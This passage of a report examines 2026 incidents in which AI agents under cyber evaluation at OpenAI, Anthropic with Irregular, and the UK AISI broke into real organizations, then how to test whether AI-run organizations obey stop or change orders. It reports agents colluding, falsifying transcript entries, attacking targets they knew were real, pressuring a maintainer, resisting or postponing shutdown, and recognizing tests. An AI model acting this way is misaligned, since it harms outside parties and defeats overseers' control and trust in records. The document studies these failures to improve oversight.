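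Blocking a known flaw gives weak protection against a system whose task is to find flaws, though it is a sensible repair for a faulty circuit. The alarm of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the break-in, because staff already knew the agents were misusing the store. OpenAI has since started writing rules on who can stop a test and when, which suggests its earlier rules were not clear enough.

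Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitors raised another alarm because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

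### OpenAI's account and the independent one

The two August reports agree on the main events but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and his colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a general way to produce the secret answers, but expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. Keeping solutions off the internet would have removed much of the reason for the attack if OpenAI is right, but would have made little difference if Wijk and his colleagues are.

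The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that agents recognized the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% took part.

The reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent thought and did. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read records other than these transcripts. The false entries were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Planners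 who intend to check transcripts after a test therefore need a copy that the system can't change.

OpenAI set the period that the independent investigation covered and could remove any unpublished information. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

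They also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired. The account is believable because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and called for the kind of access American air-crash investigators have. METR itself wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

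### Anthropic, Meta and the contractor Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations across six of 141,006 runs. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for several developers. Claude had to find secret information on another machine. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

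In four runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company behind it, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

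A false statement about the internet led the models to take real systems for part of an exercise, the reverse of the mistake in Hawaii, where the words "this is not a drill" led an officer to take a drill for a real attack. The false statement explains how the attacks began, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after it eventually recognized, in all four runs, that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package might be a real attack, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents can't show whether newer models behave better.

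The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic (2026) later reported that its first search had missed a case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Staff found the case in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

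On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make models behave as intended. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both. It said the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later account fits the transcripts better, since the open connection can't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it knew the target was real.

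The same Irregular test affected other developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organizations during tests with the contractor. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reported, with a caveat about the sourcing, that Meta had confirmed its evaluator's mistake gave a Muse Spark model internet access.

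Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying problem. The test measured whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name is not in use, but it missed the real website because few people knew of it. It argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's abilities or behaviour, because the website was poorly protected. This is a fair point about ability, but weak security explains little about behaviour, because it doesn't give a model a reason to attack a site.

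Irregular says these failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester who ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. Developers run far more simulations than that, so even very rare failures will happen somewhere. They are hard to find because the records of a hacking test are full of activity that would look suspicious anywhere else.

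### The UK institute that left the internet open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, as expected, but AISI had not expected the agents to use the internet against real people.

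In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, then posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left public instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

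The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Given that access and the disabled filters, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI addressed a similar point in its report, admitting that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

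AISI also mistakenly told some agents that there was no permitted way to complete the task. This doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents with correct instructions carried out some of them too.

### Mistakes in the set-up and choices of realism

| | OpenAI, ExploitGym | Anthropic, with Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary the planners assumed | No internet, and agents unable to contact each other | No internet | Agents would use the internet only for their task |
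| How agents got out | Unknown flaw in a shared service | Connection left open by mistake | Connection left open on purpose |
| Chosen for realism | Filters off | Filters off, lifelike fictional companies | Filters off, open internet |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security monitoring |
| Time before the testers knew | 9 days after the break-in began | About 3 months, and 7 for the January case | About 3 days |

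The Irregular cases resulted from accidental errors in how the tests were set up. AISI's resulted from a decision to make the testing realistic, and faulty instructions made the problem worse. OpenAI's involved both accident and choice. The company tried to seal off its agents and failed, but it had also chosen to remove the filters and let some agents work for a very long time, and it kept the test going after an alarm.

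AISI's choice is the hardest to defend, because comparing two simulated networks does not require access to the public internet. A list of approved download sites would have given the agents their tools at much less risk, although OpenAI's package store shows that such a list does not protect completely. An open connection is easier to justify when a test measures what a criminal could do with the model. Irregular argues that such tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet.

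Agents caused trouble in about one in 12 of AISI's runs and one in 23,501 of those that Anthropic first reviewed. The tasks and models were different, and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no open internet connection, so these figures don't measure the effect of internet access. But they suggest that testers shouldn't rely on a model's training to keep it within bounds when it has that access.

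Removing the filters was reasonable in all these tests, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it left the test environment to provide most of the protection. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software of its public product made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Testers can keep some of this protection without changing what they measure by having a separate monitor watch each run and end it if the agent goes beyond the test's limits.

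### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search turned up suspicious transcripts. By the end of August it had resumed both its own evaluations and those run by outside partners. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

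OpenAI has since adopted an abort condition. Monitors read the agents' reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have ended the run on 27 June, when staff had already confirmed that the alarm was real. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it is judging with hindsight.

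Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because it still applies if somebody has left a connection open.
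- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes outside its limits.

Anthropic admitted that before July it had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs. AISI is introducing monitoring during runs and will require staff to justify giving agents internet access. Irregular plans to recheck its invented company names before each run, since someone could register a matching web address at any time. Testers could also use web addresses that nobody can register, but a model might then detect that it was being tested and behave differently. AISI and Anthropic both plan to have METR review their incidents.

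Some questions about an AI model's behaviour can be tested without connecting it to any real system. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Another AI model made up the response to every command, so the trained model could not reach any real system. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Simulations like this can show whether a model would try to attack outsiders, but they can't reveal an unknown flaw in the real sandbox, such as the one in OpenAI's package store.

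## Giving a realistic test order to an organization run by AI

A test order checks whether an AI-run organization will change course when its principal tells it to, whereas the evaluations of 2026 tested what AI agents could break into.

### How far AI-run work has gone

The closest things to an AI-run organization today are the research departments of AI companies and some small retail experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, "leads" is one level below full autonomy and means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction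 while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at the top level, where the AI would also identify the problem and put its solution into use by itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews to conclude that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't check the conclusion. According to an Anthropic co-founder, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a new model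 on its own.

People see little of this work directly. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people.

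At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna has more authority over a much smaller business. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The shop was meant to show how AI models behave in situations the founders expect to become common, they told ABC News (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026).

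AI agents in small trials have already shown two faults that matter for test orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna, the agent running the shop, bought more candles than it needed. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which people in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom quickly manipulated an agent running a vending machine there. An agent that buys too much can respond to a badly worded test order by buying a warehouse full of goods. If it also obeys anyone who asks cleverly, its obeying a test order is weak evidence that its principal controls it.

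### What carries over from the earlier cases

Most of the earlier precautions still apply. Purchasing agents will treat a test order as real, as NORAD's officers did with a test scenario. A supplier whose orders suddenly stop has to guess why, as Soviet commanders did during Able Archer.

The most useful difference is that a planner can copy an AI-run organization. NORAD could build a second set of computers but couldn't duplicate its officers. With AI agents, a planner can start a copy with the same instructions and memory, give it the order a hundred times at different moments, and delete it afterwards. But the planner can't copy the outside world, so somebody has to simulate the suppliers, customers and banks. The copy will behave realistically only if those simulations are realistic.

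A principal can also pause AI agents between two steps, examine what they were about to do, and let them continue, which NATO could not do with its headquarters. But a pause does not stop goods already on the road or other companies' agents. Stopping can even be the most dangerous step, as at Chernobyl, where the emergency shutdown set off the explosion.

The faster agents act, the more damage a mistake can do before someone corrects it. A billion decisions a month is about 370 a second, or some 850,000 in the 38 minutes that Hawaii took to correct its false alert. Most would be trivial, such as opening a file, but if one in a thousand placed an order or sent a message, there would be about 850 actions to reverse. A person who has to read an alarm and telephone a colleague can't be the only safeguard.

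An organization run by AI agents can also ignore a real order and claim afterwards that it mistook the order for a drill. In one of the 2026 incidents, a model went ahead with an attack after deciding that it was in a simulation. Investigators may find it hard to tell whether such an explanation is the real reason or an excuse made up later, because the records can look the same in both cases.

### Whether AI agents obey orders to stop or change course

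Results vary widely by model. In Munirathinam (2026), *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, agents began a harmless check of a server's health and received an order to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, stopped in none of 40 runs. When the order appeared at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the task anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time under the same conditions.

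*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found that newer models do much better. The researchers took recordings of AI agents from standard programming tests and real developers' sessions, cut each at ten points and inserted a request to stop, worded in six ways. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its trusted operator.

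Across 63,000 trials with seven models, agents failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one programming test, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest single failure rate, at 11.7%. Failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Doubt about who had sent the request explains only some of the failures. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request. The model Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Some failures were milder. In nearly a fifth of those the researchers classified by reason in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

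Without the signature check, agents disobeyed far more often. On the harder programming test, Fable 5's failures rose from none to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorized stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A principal who wants obedience therefore needs a way to prove that an order is genuine, and a test should include both real and forged orders. Testers should issue the forged orders on a copy, where an agent that obeys them does no damage.

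Four models had no failures in 3,000 trials each in the developers' sessions. The rule of 3/*n* would put their failure rate below 0.1%. But those trials came from only 50 sessions, and trials from the same session probably tend to turn out alike. If only the sessions count as independent, the bound is 6%. The experiment also blocked the agents' commands and asked each agent only once to stop. It did not test whether an agent would try to keep its operator from giving the order.

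A test order often tells an organization to pursue a different goal, and compliance with such an order is harder to check than compliance with an order to halt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent tried to maximize profit for 15 steps, then was told to minimize emissions for the next 10. Some model families followed the new goal much more closely than others. An earlier experiment on older models, *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its assigned goal well even after 64 steps pursuing another, while GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after 16. Agents departed from the goal more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions, so an organization can disobey an order without doing anything visibly wrong.

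### When the organization recognizes the test

Many AI models can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts of AI systems at work came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

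Those scores measure what models can recognize when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted. For evidence of how often they do, Li and colleagues cite models' written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in one kind of test. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are minimums, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

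Recognising a test can distort its result in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Li and colleagues cite other researchers who altered the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested in several models and found that the models' behaviour in safety tests changed.

An order to stop can make a session look more like a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models how likely each transcript was to come from a test. For the developers' sessions, the average estimate was 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it. The estimate with the request was lower when the request came late in the session, after more genuine work. However, transcripts from real use in a separate collection scored about 0.81, so a score of 0.79 doesn't show that a session is a test.

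The rise from 0.43 also matters because a genuine order to stop would probably look just as unusual as a test. An organization that suspects tests because they interrupt its routine will therefore suspect real orders too. Disguising tests better won't solve this, so the organization needs to obey an authenticated order whether or not it suspects a test.

### The dilemma over secrecy

Announcing that an order is a test makes it safer, because suppliers don't panic, human staff know whom to call, and nobody mistakes the order for a sign of trouble. But an organization that knows it is being tested can obey the order and still refuse a later one.

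An invented calculation shows how much secrecy is worth. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that its organization is unreliable, meaning it would refuse an order that seriously conflicted with its work. A reliable organization carries out 98% of test orders and fails the rest through ordinary mistakes. If an unreliable one carries out a test order with probability *q*, the board's estimate after a successful test should be:

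0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9 × 0.98)

| How often an unreliable organization carries out the test order | Chance it is unreliable after a success | Chance it is unreliable after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the order looks real and matters to it) | 3.3% | 80% |
| 80% (it suspects a test, or the order costs it little) | 8.3% | 53% |
| 98% (somebody announced the test) | 10% | 10% |

If the board announces a test, it can learn whether the message arrives and the equipment works, but not whether the organization is willing to carry out a real order. A secret test is informative about willingness only if the order also matters to the organization, because success with a trivial order barely changes the board's estimate.

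The planner can avoid part of the dilemma by choosing whom to tell. As in the Hawaii drill, only those being tested need to be surprised. But agents may read an organization's email, calendars and chat, so a notice to the finance director can reach the purchasing agents within seconds. People who need to know should hear about the test by telephone or through a system the agents can't read.

The principal can also announce that test orders will come during the year without saying which orders they are. This reveals little, since capable models already suspect tests, and it lets the principal add a standing rule that the organization must carry out every authenticated order as real until an authenticated message withdraws it. The organization then can't defend its conduct by saying it thought an order was a drill.

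It also helps if the order is useful in itself. For example, a distributor has good business reasons to find out whether it can manage without its largest supplier. The board can give that order without a false explanation, and obeying it is right whether or not it is a test. It is best to avoid false statements anyway, since one about internet access contributed to several of the 2026 break-ins.

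Finally, the principal should write down beforehand what the order is, when it will end and what will count as obedience, and leave the dated record with somebody independent. Then the organization can't claim that a real order was a drill, and the principal can't pass off a bad order as a test after it has caused damage. AI companies may soon have suitable people to hold such records. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

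### When repeated tests teach an organization to wait

Suppose a board issues one test order a month and withdraws each within two days, while a real order of the same kind comes once every two years. Then 24 of every 25 orders are tests. An agent that wants to avoid needless work would have good reason to wait two days to see whether the board withdraws the order. Its guess that an order was a test would usually be right, but it would act two days late in the emergency the board was preparing for.

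Agents could learn this from their notes on past orders or from old messages. The developer may also train the next model on records that include the tests. A planner can keep test records in an archive that the agents can't read, but traces will remain in suppliers' emails and in the gap in the sales figures.

There is little direct evidence on how strong this effect would be. Biyani and colleagues made one request in each trial, so their results don't show how a model responds after repeated false alarms. They do show that suspicion matters, since 38.6% of failures to stop on the harder programming test came with a statement that the request looked suspicious.

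The best remedy is to let most test orders run their full course. An organization that moves its orders for 48 hours and then moves them back has carried out a complete, ordinary instruction, and it could not have avoided the work by waiting. The principal still has to practise withdrawing orders, but can do so mainly on copies. Real orders also provide evidence at no extra risk, since the board can check how quickly and fully the organization responded to a budget change or a decision to drop a product.

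### An invented example: moving a supplier's orders for 48 hours

The distributor and figures in this example are hypothetical. The company's AI agents place 5,000 purchase orders a day at an average of $200 each. The largest supplier receives 20% of them, or 1,000 a day. The board orders the company to place that share with other suppliers for 48 hours and then return to normal.

The order affects 2,000 purchases. The other suppliers charge $6 more for each, which comes to $12,000. The distributor must also cancel 40 lorry collections it had booked from the largest supplier, which costs $30 per collection, or another $1,200. The whole test costs $13,200, less than 1% of the $2 million the distributor spends on goods in those two days.

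Now suppose the board withdraws the order at hour 30. By then the agents have moved 1,250 purchases. If they conclude from the withdrawal that these should have gone to the usual supplier, they may place all 1,250 again without cancelling the first ones. The company would have ordered $250,000 of goods twice, almost 19 times the planned cost of the test. It could sell or return some of the goods, but it would first have to pay for and store them.

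The planner therefore has to design the recall first, even though the board may never use it. After that, the planner's choices are as follows.

The first runs should use a copy of the company's agents, with recorded orders from a recent week and simulated suppliers. The planner can give the order at many different moments, try forged versions, and withdraw it at hour 30. These runs might well reveal the double ordering at no cost. A small live test can follow. Moving a tenth of the supplier's orders would cost $1,320 and show whether the planner's order gets through the real purchasing system.

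**Recipients.** The board should send the order by the route it would use in an emergency, with the same digital signature, because the test also checks the route. The board must also know where the order could go next. A managing agent may send a summary to hundreds of purchasing agents and leave out "for 48 hours". Every copy of the order should carry the end time, and the purchasing software should enforce it even if an agent fails to.

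The board should warn suppliers before the test. Without an explanation, the largest supplier, which will lose $200,000 of orders a day, might offer the goods to someone else or cut the distributor's credit. The remaining suppliers will see their orders rise by a quarter on average, from 4,000 a day to 5,000, and need to confirm that they have the stock. As with notice of military exercises, the warning should state what the suppliers will see and when it will end. The board should telephone a named person at each firm and ask them to keep the notice out of any system that exchanges messages with the distributor's agents.

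A test of ordinary purchasing doesn't need any protection removed, unlike hacking evaluations, which need the model's filters switched off. Spending limits, fraud checks and monitoring should all stay on, and agents should get no new permissions. The board can exempt goods whose late arrival might hurt somebody, such as medicines.

The company also needs a cut-off that doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. Munirathinam tested software outside the agent that ended the agent's run when it detected the halt signal. It worked in all 120 trials with six models, compared with 23% when the agents were only asked to stop. The result is unsurprising, since the software was built to do this, and the trials used simulated tools, but it still supports putting the off switch outside the agent. For the distributor, the equivalent is a bank or payment system that can refuse new purchases.

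**Abort conditions.** The agents should not decide when the test has gone wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) describes 97 analytical tasks, some of which the agent should have abandoned because an earlier step had failed. GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped in 23% of those cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, it correctly stopped in 79%, but its accuracy on the tasks it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time.

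So the limits need to be numbers that somebody outside the agents can read, for example:

- The extra cost passes $15,000.
- A replacement supplier rejects or delays more than 50 orders.
- Agents place more than 300 orders in an hour, compared with an average of about 208.
- An agent asks an outsider to help get the order reversed.

The payment system itself should enforce the hourly limit. If the agents again tried to place 1,250 orders at once, at most 300, worth $60,000, would go through in that hour, and an alarm would alert staff while they still had time to act. Purchasing volume varies by hour, so the planner would set the limit from the company's own records. One person and a deputy should each have authority to end the test at any hour.

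**Recall.** AI agents do not reliably handle withdrawn instructions well. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to account for changes they had already made. An agent told only that "the previous order is withdrawn" could easily make both mistakes.

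At hour 30 the board has three possible instructions:

| Instruction | Effect on the 1,250 purchases already moved | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are and send new orders to the usual supplier | They arrive from other suppliers | $8,700 |
| Cancel them and order again from the usual supplier | They arrive later, if every cancellation succeeds | $38,700, at $30 a cancellation |
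| Order again from the usual supplier without cancelling | They arrive twice | $8,700, plus $250,000 of surplus goods |

Leaving the purchases alone is best, because the extra $6 on each comes to $7,500, while cancelling them all would cost $37,500. The recall message could read: "From now on, send new orders to the usual suppliers. Leave every order already placed as it is. Do not place any order a second time." The board should sign it in advance and store it where the person in charge can send it at once, as Hawaii's officials should have done with their correction.

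*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary. In the example, that might be the distributor, the firm that runs its purchasing software, or both. They should agree beforehand who will call the suppliers if duplicate orders get through.

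Before the test begins, the board needs to set a figure for what counts as compliance. It might require that from the second hour at least 95% of the supplier's usual share of purchases goes to other suppliers, and that purchasing returns to normal within two hours of the end of the test. The board should get the count from the suppliers or the bank, because the agents' own reports may be wrong.

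An organization should count as obeying if it checks the signature, asks one question, or objects while carrying out the order, but silence should not count as obedience. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, in 77% of the failures the agent kept working without refusing or postponing, so a board that looked only for refusals would have missed those failures.

The agents might also fail more subtly, by buying two days' worth of goods from the largest supplier just before the test begins. Every purchase during the 48 hours would then follow the order, but the supplier's business would hardly change. The board should therefore compare the whole week with a normal one. It should also consider whether the agents tried to comply but couldn't. If the other suppliers ran out of stock, the test has revealed a weakness in the supply chain and provides little evidence about obedience.

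### For and against live test orders

The best argument for a live test is that a test on a copy can't show whether a real order would get through. The order has to pass from the board through a signature system and a managing agent to many purchasing agents, and then to other companies' software, and a fault at any point can stop it. Board members need practice too, because an emergency is a bad time to try a step for the first time, as Hawaii's officials found, or to learn that the only person with the signing key is away.

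The tests can also be inexpensive. Four full tests a year would cost the distributor $52,800. Ignoring a real order, such as one to withdraw unsafe goods from sale, might cost it $5 million. In that case, the tests would be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly chance of ignoring such an order by just over one percentage point. This assumes that the tests cause no serious accident, and one round of double ordering could cancel several years of benefit.

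The best argument against these tests is that a test order has to be cheap and easy to withdraw, and an unreliable organization has the least reason to refuse such orders. It may move a supplier's business for two days without difficulty and still resist an order to shut down or to hand its work to another AI system. A string of successes could then make the board overconfident and lead it to cut back on other checks.

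This is a strong reason not to rely on successful tests, but a weaker reason not to test. Even in the middle row of the board's table, where an unreliable organization usually obeys, one failure raises the chance of unreliability from 10% to 53%. Live tests also reveal lost messages and duplicate orders, which can ruin an emergency order even when the organization is willing to obey. Copies are better for testing willingness, because the planner can give them orders nobody would dare give the real company, such as an order to close down. A sensible programme would test copies this way often and run a live test perhaps once or twice a year, using an order worth carrying out anyway.

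The board should not give even that order until it has decided what to do if the organization refuses. If the board can't freeze payments, replace the agents or keep essential deliveries going by other means, a refusal will leave it worse off. In finding out that it has lost control, the board will also have shown the organization's agents that they can refuse.
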